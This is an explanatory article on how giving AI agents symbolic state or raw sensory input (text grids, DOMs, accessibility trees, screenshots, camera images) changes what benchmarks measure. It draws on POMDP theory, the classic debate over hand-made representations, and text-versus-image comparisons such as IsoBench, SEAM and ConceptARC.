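# Symbolic State versus Raw Sensory Input in Testing AI Agents

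## What an agent is given to see

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action until it finishes a task or runs out of time. Researchers test agents in video games, on web pages, in desktop software and on robots, many of them simulated. Whoever designs a test must decide whether the agent receives exact, structured facts at each step, such as the coordinates of every object, or what a camera or screen would show. This choice affects the agent's score and sometimes how the tested models rank. In safety tests, it can also affect which failures researchers find.

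### One board, two inputs

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto marked goals. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave seven vision-language models (language models that also accept images) every Sokoban board in their test as both text and a picture. In the text form, each line of characters is one row of the board, where `#` is a wall, `_` is floor, `.` is a goal, `$` is a box and `@` is the player. The line `#@_$.#` means wall, player, floor, box, goal, wall, and two moves to the right put the box on the goal. The picture form shows the same board as a drawing with brick walls, plank floors, red rings for goals, orange crates for boxes and a blue figure for the player. The prompts for the two forms give the rules, the question and the answer format in the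 same words, and differ only in the sentences that describe the board.

A model that reads the text is given the contents of every cell, but it still has to count characters to find a cell's row and column, work out what each move would do, and search for a plan. Before it can evaluate moves and plan, a model that looks at the picture has to find where one cell ends and the next begins, match each drawing to a kind of object, and count rows and columns by eye. The counting was the hard part for the weaker models, which benefited far more from numbers printed along the edges of the picture than from any change to the look of the cells.

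A third form is a plain list, such as "player at row 3, column 2; box at row 4, column 4". The agent then doesn't have to count rows and columns, but it does have to work out which things are next to each other. *GlyphBench* (2026) takes games from an older benchmark, BALROG, and presents them as grids of symbols. BALROG describes some of these games in words, listing the visible objects and their positions relative to the agent. Although both forms are text, the change raised 12 of 20 average scores and lowered three.

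### State, observation and privileged information

The state of an environment is the full set of facts about it at one moment, as the simulator, game engine or program stores them. An observation is what the agent receives, which may be all of the state, part of it or a noisy trace. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a teaching text on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), calls an environment fully observed when the agent can observe the whole state and partially observed when it cannot. OpenAI also cautions that notation in the field often uses the symbol for state when the agent has only an observation. A paper that refers to an agent's "state" may therefore mean a camera image.

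Symbolic input is an observation made up of named, structured values, such as coordinates, lists, text or markup. Raw sensory input is an observation made up of unprocessed sensor signals, such as camera images, screenshots or depth maps (which record the distance to each point in view). Either kind can show the whole state or only part of it. The Sokoban picture shows the whole state, while the symbolic version of the survival game *Craftax* (2024) hides most of the game's world. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), that version contains the squares close to the player, the player's belongings, health and hunger, and a few other readings. In the larger variant of the game, the software also blanks out every square that is too dark to see. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise gives a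 language model a short text summary with a local view and no access to the full map.

Privileged information means facts that a test gives an agent but that the agent's sensors could not supply in the situation the test represents. Whether a fact is privileged depends on that situation. If a test represents a real kitchen, the exact position of a cup is privileged information for a simulated robot. A chess program that plays on a server can be given the exact position of every piece without privilege, because the server sends those positions.

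Organisers have to set rules for what an agent may receive, and these rules vary. The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a competition in simulated household chores. Its *Evaluation and Rules* for 2026 allow colour images, depth and proprioception (the robot's readings of its own joints). They bar object states, the target object's position, the robot's own position in the scene, and ground-truth segmentation, which labels every pixel with the object it belongs to. The 2025 edition permitted segmentation in its standard track, even though it had a separate track for privileged information. Both editions let teams use privileged information in training, so the restriction applies only to what the robot receives during the test.

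### From simulator memory to live camera

The richest input is the full simulator state, which comes straight from the physics software, leaves out almost nothing, and is more precise than any sensor. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, used it in one setting of a large test of coding agents (language models that write and run programs) on simulated robots. Test builders can also give an agent less. BEHAVIOR's *Benchmark Setup* starts from onboard sensors and lists easier alternatives: the robot's location, a list of the objects present, a graph of all objects with their properties and relations, and anything the simulator can report.

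Video games keep similar facts in memory, and a researcher can write code that reads them out. The extracted data may include things a player could not see, such as an enemy behind a wall, and it lacks whatever the researcher did not extract. Designers can also add facts. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple task in which an agent picks up a blue pyramid on a nine-by-nine grid. The agent's input includes the pyramid's position and also the distance and direction to it, so the agent does not have to calculate them by subtracting positions.

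Some symbolic inputs are closer to pictures. According to ARC Prize's *Game Schema*, agents in the ARC-AGI-3 games receive grids of up to 64 by 64 cells, each holding a whole number from 0 to 15 that stands for a state or colour. The objects in a grid are not labelled, so the agent has to work out which cells belong together, much as it would from an image.

On the web, the fullest symbolic input is the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's structured record of every element on a page, written out as HTML. It includes elements that the user cannot see and gives little idea of how the finished page looks. In *Beyond Pixels*, Schiepanski and Piël (2025) point to pages whose DOM exceeds a megabyte, or around a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read). Developers therefore prune it. Schiepanski and Piël's method merges nested containers, drops the sentences it ranks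 as least relevant and strips out minor attributes, and each step involves a judgement about what the agent will need.

The accessibility tree lists a page's interface elements with their roles and labels. Browsers produce it for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. Playwright, a browser-automation tool, passes it to language models. In Playwright's example, a to-do list page is reduced to a few lines, including one for a text box labelled "What needs to be done?" with the reference e5. The tree leaves out layout and appearance, and it doesn't show what a button does if the page's developer forgot to label it.

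Set-of-marks draws numbered boxes on the screenshot so that the agent can name a number instead of giving a position. The harness, which is the software that prepares a model's input, keeps its memory and carries out its actions, usually draws the boxes from the page's code. The marks therefore show the agent which parts of the page it can click, which it would have to guess from a plain screenshot. In the version that Schiepanski and Piël used as their baseline, the numbers also came with a text list of each element's type and wording. A test that reports such input as "screenshots" is actually giving the agent a mixture of images and symbolic information.

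In another mixture, a separate vision model describes the image in text for a language model to read. The description leaves out some of what the image shows and may include objects that were never there, so either model could have caused a bad score. A test can also provide captions alongside the image. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built a suite of visual tasks with removable layers of software that add captions, rules or a history of past steps without changing the underlying task. Captions helped the models learn in every environment the researchers tried.

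A plain screenshot comes from the browser, operating system or game engine and shows roughly what a human user would see, without anything off-screen. Someone still has to choose its resolution. The pixel version of Craftax shrinks each square to 7 by 7 pixels in the simpler game but keeps 10 by 10 in the full game, which displays two-digit numbers that need smaller type. Model providers may resize images again before the model processes them. In 2025 Schiepanski and Piël considered this resizing enough to rule out precise clicking.

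A real camera on a robot or car adds blur, glare, noise and delay, and other objects block its view. Most tests use simulated cameras instead, usually with cleaner images. In the sensor-only settings of Wang and colleagues' test, the agent gets calibrated colour images, depth on request, and joint readings. The software never sends it object positions, segmentation, the scene files or the rule that decides success.

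### What changes along with the input

The input gap is the difference between an agent's scores on the same tasks with symbolic input and with raw sensory input. Measuring it properly takes an ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps one component and keeps the rest fixed. This is difficult because other conditions tend to change along with the input.

The actions available to an agent can also differ with its input. An agent that reads Playwright's accessibility tree clicks on an element by its reference number, and clicking at an x-y position is optional. An agent with only a screenshot has to give a position. If it misses the button, it may have misread the page, or it may have read the page correctly and aimed badly. A position also goes out of date when the layout shifts. In robotics, the choice of controls can have a very large effect. Anthropic found that language models mostly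 fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller trained beforehand.

In Wang and colleagues' Privileged Setting, the agent can read the full state and restart the task as often as it likes, which lets it find a solution by trial and error. It can also call planning routines where the original benchmark provides them. The Standard Setting removes access to the full state and, for most tasks, the resets. The two settings therefore differ in much more than input. When the researchers restored resets and exact object positions separately for the strongest agent, resets helped it more.

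Tests also differ in whether the simulated world waits while the agent thinks. It stops in the Standard Setting and keeps moving in a Realtime variant, where an agent that needs a minute to study an image may act too late. In most sampled attempts in the Standard Setting, the agent looked at the sensor readings and chose one short burst of movement at a time, whereas in nearly all the Realtime attempts it relied on a program. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, the simulator waits for the robot's software to respond, but the waiting time counts against a fixed time limit.

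### Performance and competence

Performance is the score an agent obtains, and competence is the ability that people take the score to show. The Sokoban test illustrates that models with similar performance can differ widely in competence. Five of the seven models solved almost no boards from pictures, so their scores were nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues then gave the models smaller questions about the same kind of board: what is in this cell, where is it, what would one move do, and where is the player after ten moves? One of the five could apply the rules well from text and went wrong mainly in reading the picture. The other four could not reliably predict the result of a single move even from text. Practice in reading boards later improved the first model's play but did not help a model limited by its grasp of the rules.

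High scores need the same care. An agent that tidies a simulated kitchen when given every object's coordinates has shown that it can plan and carry out the chore with that information, but not that it can find the objects itself. Wang and colleagues make this point about their own Privileged results, which they treat as an approximate upper bound. Symbolic input is still the fairer test for a researcher studying planning, because poor perception can hide an agent's planning ability. But the planning score is misleading when someone uses it to predict how a robot with a camera will perform.

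### Why test builders choose symbolic input

Speed is often the main reason to use symbolic input. Craftax's main experiments use the symbolic version because it runs significantly faster. Speed matters at the scale of *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), whose experiments trained an agent for 100 billion steps on symbolic input and turned the results into pictures only afterwards, for human readers. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), another fast set of grid games, offers both forms. Symbolic observations "greatly simplify perception", while images make the tasks harder and slow down both simulation and training. More detailed images slow simulation further. On the BEHAVIOR Challenge's reference machine, the simulator runs at about 25 frames a second with small colour images and about 14 with full-size colour and depth.

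The argument that symbolic input costs less is weaker, because it holds only after someone has cut the input down. Playwright describes its snapshots as far cheaper than either screenshots or a dump of the DOM, which is plausible for a short accessibility tree. But Schiepanski and Piël estimate that a full-page screenshot takes only some thousands of tokens, so the largest raw DOMs take at least a hundred times as many.

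Test builders also want results that they can repeat and explain. A reference number identifies the same button every time, whereas a guessed position may not. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a text grid that the agent can see in full, partly because this gives a simple, tightly controlled setting, and partly because even the most advanced language models did poorly and kept retracing their steps when they could see only part of the grid. Showing the whole grid is a sensible way to isolate one ability, but it removes a difficulty that agents will often face outside the laboratory. Cleaner input also does not guarantee repeatable results. The BEHAVIOR organisers warn that their simulator can give different outcomes for the same robot software on the same task, and they forbid teams from reporting only their best runs.

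Finally, some models still cannot read images, as was once true of language models in general. *PixelBench* (2026), a test of drawing pixel art, includes five models without image input, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 Flash. These models receive their own drawings as a grid of characters, one for each pixel, with a key to the colours. The test also runs GPT-6 Astra, which can read images, with and without vision, keeping the tools, prompt and budget the same. The difference between the two scores measures the effect of seeing the picture.

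## Why the form of the input changes what a test measures

Suppose a simulated robot has to fetch a mug from a kitchen, and the test designer replaces its camera images with a short list of object positions. The robot's score will probably rise, and it may do so for any of three reasons.

The list may contain information that camera images don't. If the mug is in a closed cupboard, the list gives its position at once, while a robot with only a camera would have to open doors until it found the mug.

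The list may also contain facts that the camera shows, but in an easier form. When the mug is in plain view, a robot could in principle work out its position from a colour image and a depth map. An entry such as "mug: 1.2, 0.4, 0.9" saves the robot that work but adds no new information.

The designer also chooses which objects to include in the symbolic state. The simulator may track several hundred objects, while the designer's list has only the mug, the cupboard, the table and the sink. The robot therefore no longer has to decide which objects matter. This selection is easy to overlook, because the camera may also show every object on the list.

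Researchers can measure the effects of encoding, selection and extra information separately. Zhang and colleagues presented the whole Sokoban board both as text and as a picture. Both forms contained the same information, so any difference between the two scores came from encoding. A researcher could measure selection by putting the irrelevant objects back on the robot's list and seeing how far the score falls, and could measure extra information by deleting whatever the camera cannot see.

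### Two doors and a faulty sensor

A prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. An agent that receives the full state knows which door it is and wins every time. A second agent has only a sensor that points to the correct door 80% of the time. If it takes one reading and opens the door the sensor indicates, it wins 80% of its games. Both agents choose as well as their information allows, so the 20-point gap comes entirely from the difference in their information.

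The game is a simplified form of the tiger problem, a standard teaching example in which one door hides a reward and the other a tiger. In the version in Sutton and Barto's *Partial Observability*, the agent can take a small penalty to listen, and what it hears is right 85% of the time.

The formal model for problems of this kind is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and not on anything earlier. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques from operations research to the problem of choosing the best actions in such settings. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, define the model by six components:

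| Symbol | Meaning | In the two-door game |
|---|---|---|
| S | The set of all states | Prize left, prize right, game over |
| A | The set of all actions | Listen, open left, open right |
| T(s, a, s′) | The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | Listening leaves the prize where it is; opening a door ends the game |
| R(s, a) | The reward for action a in state s | 1 for opening the prize door, otherwise 0 |
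| Z | The set of all observations | "Left" or "right" from the sensor |
| O(s′, a, z) | The probability of observing z when action a has led to state s′ | After listening, 0.8 for the correct side and 0.2 for the wrong one |

The agent never receives s itself. As Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, puts it, the action depends only on past observations and actions, and not on states. The agent could store that whole history, but it can also condense it into a belief b, which gives each state a probability b(s). After an action a and an observation z, the new belief is

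b′(s′) = O(s′, a, z) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(z | b, a)

The sum runs over every state s the agent might have been in. Pr(z | b, a) is the overall probability of observing z, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the game, the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 in each door. If the sensor points left, the belief in the left door becomes 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), which is 0.8. A second "left" would raise it to 0.94, while a "right" at that point would return it to 0.5.

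A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for each belief. Its value is the total reward the agent can expect from following it. In tasks without a fixed end, a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. V*(b) is the value of the best policy starting from belief b.

### An ideal agent never loses by knowing the state

Let V_MDP(s) be the best value available to an agent that always sees the state. (The name comes from the Markov decision process, which is the same model without Z and O.) Then for every belief b,

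V*(b) ≤ Σₛ b(s) V_MDP(s)

Ross and colleagues use the right side as an upper bound on what an agent with only observations can achieve. In the two-door game with a single reading, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 1.

The inequality holds because an agent with the full state can simulate a sensor. After each action, it can draw a random observation using the probabilities in O, then do whatever the best sensor-only agent's policy prescribes for that observation. The simulated observations have the same probabilities as real ones, errors included, so this agent earns the same reward on average as the sensor-only agent. It can do better wherever the full state gives it useful extra information.

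This argument works only if the agent receives enough of the state to reconstruct what the sensor would show. Many symbolic inputs don't contain enough. For example, an accessibility tree leaves out a page's layout, so an agent can't reconstruct the screenshot from it, and even an ideal agent might do better with the screenshot.

Of extra information, encoding and selection, only extra information raises the best possible score. If every picture of a Sokoban board corresponds to exactly one text version, an ideal agent can convert either form into the other and will score the same on both. An ideal agent also gains nothing when a designer removes irrelevant facts from its input, since it could have ignored them anyway. Encoding and selection affect scores because real agents have limited skill, memory and time, so the size of these effects depends on the agent. A gap measured on one model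 may shrink or disappear on the next.

Access to the state also changes which actions are worth taking. Hauskrecht gives the example of a doctor who can wait, order tests or operate. Tests cost money and take time, during which the disease may get worse, but they can prevent the wrong treatment. A doctor who already knew the disease would never order a test to diagnose it. Ross and colleagues point out that, under the upper bound, actions that only gather information are never worth taking. The same is true of QMDP, a slightly tighter bound that assumes all uncertainty disappears after one step. A test that gives an agent the full state therefore cannot show whether the agent would look before acting, or how well it chooses where to look.

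Supplying the full state also makes planning easier. With the full state, one round of the standard calculation takes a number of operations that grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. When the agent has only observations and a fixed number of steps, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, and researchers believe no efficient method can solve such problems in general. Without a limit on steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case. A designer who supplies the state to test planning without perception therefore also makes the planning problem much simpler.

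### When more exact input lowers a score

The inequality compares the best possible policies, but a language model follows the policy its training produced, which may make poor use of exact input.

Length is one reason the form of the input changes what a test measures. Most of a raw DOM is irrelevant to any single click, and a model may overlook the one line it needs or pick a similar one from another part of the page, even though the right line is there. If the DOM exceeds the model's input limit, the harness has to cut some of it. A screenshot leaves out much of this irrelevant material, whereas in the kitchen example the symbolic state was the more selective input.

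The format also matters because language models are trained on much more HTML and ordinary prose than robot simulator output. Many simulators store an object's orientation as four numbers called a quaternion. The values 0.707, 0, 0, 0.707 can mean that a mug has made a quarter turn on the table. These numbers are more exact than any photograph, but a model that would notice the direction of the handle in a photograph may not be able to interpret them. A change of format can also raise some scores and lower others, as the switch to symbol grids in GlyphBench did.

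Text can also make spatial layout harder to use. A language model receives a grid as one long sequence. On a board ten cells wide, with a line break after each row, the cell to the right comes one character later and the cell below comes eleven characters later. The model has to work out that both are neighbours. Tokenization can make this harder, because several consecutive wall symbols may reach the model as a single token. A model given a list of coordinates also has to work out which things are next to each other, whereas a model that reads pictures well can see this directly in a picture.

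A higher score with pictures is therefore no evidence that the pictures contained more information. The model may simply be better at using them.

### Twenty steps at 97 percent

Most agent tasks take many steps, and small errors build up, so a difference in perception accuracy that looks negligible in a test of single images can decide the outcome of a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent perceives its surroundings correctly 97% of the time at each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of a run without any perception error is 0.97^20, or about 54%. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance would be about 82%, and raising it to 90% would require about 99.5% accuracy per step.

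Assuming that errors are independent is a strong assumption, because they often have a lasting cause, such as glare on a lens or an unusual mug that the model misclassifies as a bowl. If all the errors fell in the same 3% of runs, the other 97% would be error-free at the same accuracy per step.

Perception and planning errors can occur in the same run, so the gap between scores with state and with images doesn't necessarily separate the failures due to each. Suppose an agent perceives correctly 97% of the time at each of 20 steps, plans correctly just as often, and fails the run if it makes any error. If the errors are independent, perception alone would spoil 46% of runs, and so would planning alone. Together they would spoil 70%, less than the sum of the two, because many runs would contain both kinds of error.

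The figures change further if the agent can recover from misreadings. In the two-door game, an agent that takes three readings and follows the majority wins 90% of the time, and one that takes five wins 94%. A second reading helps only if the agent can take a third, because when two readings disagree the agent is back to guessing. In the 20-step task, an agent that corrects half of its perception errors before they do any harm has no uncorrected errors in 74% of runs, instead of 54%. Deciding to look again is a planning skill, so good planning reduces the harm from poor perception. An agent can also make a misreading more harmful by writing it into its notes and trusting them for the rest of the run. Looking again helps little when the cause of the error persists, since the same glare will probably produce the same mistake.

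Changing the input can reverse the ranking of two models, and each ranking is correct for its own conditions. Suppose model A plans correctly at 99% of steps and perceives correctly at 95%, while model B plans correctly at 97% and perceives correctly at 99%, and neither recovers from errors. When the test supplies the state, A completes 82% of 20-step tasks and B completes 54%. When the models work from images, A completes 29% and B completes 44%.

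### The dispute over hand-made input

Researchers were arguing about these effects long before language models. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to programs that reason about descriptions written by people. A researcher might reduce a room with a chair in it to a few facts, such as that people can sit or stand on the chair, and give the program only those facts. Brooks considered that reduction the hard part of intelligence, and the researcher had already done it for the program. He proposed building complete robots that sense and act in the real world from the beginning, largely without internal descriptions of it. Kirsh's *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991) accepted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning or thought, but argued that theories of perception, learning and control still need representations.

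In *High-level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992), David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter applied the complaint about ready-made descriptions to two well-known programs. One was BACON, which searched tables of measurements for scientific laws. Its creators credited it with discovering Kepler's third law, which relates the time a planet takes to orbit the sun to its distance from the sun. The law is not hard to find given the right two columns of numbers. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the sun as the Earth is and takes 1.88 times as long to go round. The cube of the first number and the square of the second are both about 3.5. For Jupiter, at 5.20 and 11.86, they are both about 141. BACON's creators had already selected the relevant measurements for it, whereas Kepler had to find out which of many measurements mattered. Chalmers and colleagues called this advantage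 "20-20 hindsight".

Chalmers and colleagues also criticized the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a model of how people understand analogies. SME takes two descriptions, each a set of statements. One might include the statement that planets revolve around the sun, and the other that electrons revolve around the nucleus. SME proposes matches between individual statements and discards those that conflict, for example by pairing the sun with two different things. It combines the remaining matches into a few overall interpretations and ranks highest the ones that connect whole systems of relations. Where one description has a statement that the other lacks, SME carries it over as a guess. Chalmers and colleagues objected that people had written the descriptions in just the form that made the analogy work.

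Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, defended SME, which they had helped to build. They agreed that the results depend heavily on the descriptions. In their example, a person might encode a red ball as `colour(ball) = red` on one occasion and as `red(ball)` on another. Both express the same fact, but SME can match a function such as colour with a different function if that helps a larger structure to fit, whereas an attribute such as red has to match exactly. However, they denied that the inputs contained only what the program needed. SME's descriptions usually included irrelevant facts and misleading matches, and in several systems other programs had produced many of the descriptions.

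They also applied the same criticism to Copycat, the program that Hofstadter's group offered as a better model. Copycat solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does aabbcc change to?", but it receives the letters as symbols rather than images. Its designers also chose by hand which concepts could stand in for one another, and how readily. The criticism still applies to SME, but Copycat shows that a program can build some of its own descriptions and still skip most of perception.

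The 1992 paper also made the stronger claim that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought "even in principle", because what a person needs to perceive depends on the task. There is good evidence that it does. In an experiment that Forbus and colleagues describe, people compared an ambiguous drawing of a creature's hand with one of two others. They reported three prongs when they saw it beside a three-pronged hand and four when they saw it beside a four-pronged one. A description fixed in advance would have been wrong for one of the groups.

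Forbus and colleagues answered that processes can depend on each other and still be separate, as breathing and blood circulation are. PHINEAS, a system that used SME, received a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick is put into cold water. It had no theory of heat, so it found a similar case of flowing liquid, used SME to compare the two, and proposed that something flows from the brick to the water. When the comparison left a gap, such as what the heat flows through, it searched its background knowledge and compared again. PHINEAS is a convincing answer to the claim that separate modules cannot build new descriptions together, but a weaker answer to Brooks, because its input was already a tidy description of temperatures rather than readings from a thermometer or a camera.

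### Judging a score against a claim

In *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, Morrison and Dietrich (1995) had already proposed settling much of the dispute by asking what each program's creators said it could do. BACON's creators said that it made discoveries. Finding the relevant data is a large part of discovery, so the criticism of BACON was fair. SME was a model of comprehension. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system already knows which two things to compare, so a program that models this person can also start from two descriptions. But Morrison and Dietrich noted that Gentner's main papers left it unclear whether the theory also covered how people think of new analogies. If it did, the ready-made descriptions would be a serious flaw.

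The same test works for AI agents. Whether an input inflates a score depends on the stated claim about where the agent will work. For instance, Wang and colleagues' full-state scores are inflated only if someone uses them to predict how robots with cameras will perform. A card-playing search program that can see its opponent's hidden cards has an inflated score under any claim about real play, because it won't be able to see those cards in a real game.

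Many agents will never need a camera. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argued that operating systems and databases are also real-world environments, and cheaper to experiment in. An agent that manages a database will receive exact text when deployed, so its test should use exact text too. Testing it on screenshots of the tables would probably understate its ability.

Selecting the input can still inflate such an agent's score. If the company's database has 400 tables and the test supplies only the three that contain the answer, the format is realistic, but the designer has already found the relevant tables for the agent.

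## The same problem as text and as a picture

Like the Sokoban test, several other tests measure the effect of encoding by giving a model the same problem as text and as a picture. A chess position, for example, can be a drawing of the board or a line of text in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), which lists the pieces row by row.

The comparison works only if the two forms are equivalent, and they often differ slightly. A model's software may shrink the picture until details disappear. FEN records some facts that a picture of the board doesn't show, such as whether a player may still castle. The text may resemble or repeat the model's training data. Some formats also reveal part of the answer.

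### IsoBench and SEAM

*IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of this kind, with 1,887 problems in mathematics, science, graph algorithms and chess. Switching from text to images lowered the average score by 28.7 points for Claude 3 Opus, 18.7 for GPT-4 Turbo and 14.9 for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

Some of that gap depended on which text format the researchers used. In a chess task, GPT-4 Turbo had to say who won a game. It was right 54.3% of the time from a picture of the final board, 50.4% from FEN and 85.7% from PGN, a notation that records every move. PGN contains more information than the final board, so it is not really equivalent to the picture. In another task, the model had to say whether a graph made of straight segments had two or three breakpoints. It scored 5.9% from the graphs, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and 96.1% from code. Each segment is listed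 separately in the code, so the model could count segments without working out what the graph looks like.

While building the test, Fu and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to describe the figures in the science questions, but its descriptions often included reasoning and outside knowledge that raised the scores. One of the researchers then wrote the descriptions by hand.

*SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tests models in subjects where experts already use both a text notation and a visual one. It has 3,200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Of the 21 models tested, 18 did better overall with text. The other three were small models with scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the strongest models.

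| Subject | Text form | Picture form | GPT-5, text / picture | Claude Opus 4.1, text / picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | FEN | Board | 71.0 / 74.6 | 80.6 / 71.8 |
| Chemistry | SMILES, a line of letters and symbols | Diagram of the molecule | 91.0 / 75.8 | 94.5 / 85.1 |
| Music | ABC notation | Sheet music | 80.6 / 34.3 | 58.1 / 34.8 |
| Graph theory | Table of 0s and 1s | Dots joined by lines | 79.1 / 68.4 | 97.4 / 39.4 |
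| All | | | 80.4 / 63.2 | 82.7 / 57.8 |

The gap depends on the subject. In chess, more than half of the models did better with the picture. Tang and colleagues describe chemistry in similar terms, but in their own results, 19 of the 21 models scored higher with text.

Image quality is probably not the main cause. Changing the resolution, removing the colour or turning the pictures upside down moved scores by at most about three points. In the graph problems, the researchers traced some errors to the way vision models cut an image into patches. When a cut fell near where two lines crossed, models tended to invent or misplace connections there. Text also caused errors, because the models' software split chemical formulas and chess positions written in FEN notation into meaningless fragments. Splitting FEN into sensible units made almost no difference to the one model they retested, perhaps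 because it had never trained on text split that way.

GPT-5 gave the same answer to the text and picture forms of a question 62.7% of the time. Given its score on each form, chance agreement would be about 53%, so GPT-5 often failed on different questions in the two forms, and seeing both could help it. When given both, GPT-5 solved 99.9% of the graph problems, but Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly worse overall than with text alone. *Compose and Fuse* (2025) reran part of IsoBench and also found little or no benefit from adding the picture to the text.

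### Grid puzzles and the rules behind the answers

The gap is far wider in puzzles whose answer is a picture. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids and must work out the rule that links them, then apply it to a new grid. In text form, each grid usually becomes rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. ConceptARC is a set of easier puzzles in the same format, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, reported that the version of GPT-4 that reads images did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only version.

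*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three later models on 480 ConceptARC items, presented both as digits and as images. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% from digits and 5.6% from images. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 66.0% to 4.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 60.2% to 5.2%. People, who saw only the images, solved 73%.

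Much of this gap may come from copying rather than reasoning. In both forms the models had to answer with a grid of digits, so a model that had seen colours had to convert every cell, and a single wrong cell made the answer wrong. The models often got even the size of the grid wrong. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) had earlier tested whether GPT-4o could copy a few small grids into digits. GPT-4o got the size right about half the time and never got a whole grid right. When Beger and colleagues let the models run Python, o3's score on images rose to 29.2%, probably because it could analyse the picture with computer-vision software. The other two stayed below 7%.

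High scores from text are also open to doubt, because a model can reach the right grid by a shortcut. To check for this, the researchers asked each model to state its rule and judged whether it matched the one the puzzle's designers intended. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini, reading digits, proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the digit that stood for the colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples, even though the digits were arbitrary labels, but it gave the wrong answer on the new grid. About 27% of o3's correct answers from text came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure for people was about 7%, though nearly a fifth of their rules were missing or too unclear to judge.

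The size of the gap between text and image input therefore depends on whether a researcher counts correct grids or intended rules. The table gives both as percentages of all 480 items, for models that could use Python. The rule figures for text combine the published shares for correct and incorrect grids.

| Model | Correct grid, text / image | Intended rule, text / image |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 / 29.2 | 57 / 40 |
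| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 / 5.8 | 46 / 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 / 6.9 | 58 / 14 |

For o3, the gap shrinks from 46 points to 17. Its text score overstates how often it found the intended idea, and its image score understates it. Claude's gap stays above 40 points, so writing out the answer was far from its only trouble with images. A model's stated rule may not be how it solved the puzzle, but the grids matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases the team examined. Nobody has tested whether people would take similar shortcuts if they had to read the puzzles as digits.

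Beger and colleagues also replaced the ten digits with symbols such as `!` and `?`, which preserves all the information. In two runs on public puzzles from the original ARC, GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% with digits but 63% and 67% with symbols. It may have been using the digits as numbers, or it may have trained on many ARC puzzles in the standard notation. Either way, some of the apparent advantage of text comes from one familiar notation. The result is preliminary and covers a single model.

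New puzzles reduce the risk that a model has already seen the answers. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,600 newly generated puzzles, presented as text, with ten test grids each. The best model solved an average of 63.5% of the grids, but no model solved all ten grids in more than 24% of the puzzles. A model that had found the right rule should solve all ten, unless it made a mistake writing out a grid. The scores don't show how many failures were mistakes of this kind and how many came from rules that only partly worked.

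### How much of the failure is perception?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate seeing from reasoning in ARC-type puzzles. They had a model describe each image separately, so that no description could reveal the pattern across images. A model then attempted the puzzle using both the images and the descriptions. On Mini-ARC, a set of about 150 small puzzles, adding descriptions raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20%. On ACRE, a test of identifying which objects switch on a light, the weaker model LLaVA-1.5 rose from 22% to 34.5% with its own descriptions and to 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o alone scored 93%.

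The ACRE result is strong evidence that LLaVA's main problem was perception, since it reasoned well enough once a better model described the scene. The Mini-ARC result is less clear. The researchers read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of failures across their tests to perception, but they classified each failure by its earliest mistake. If a model misread a grid and also failed to find the rule, only the misreading was counted. Even with descriptions, GPT-4o failed four in five Mini-ARC puzzles. The prompts also told the model to look for objects, colours and shapes, which gave it some help in deciding what matters.

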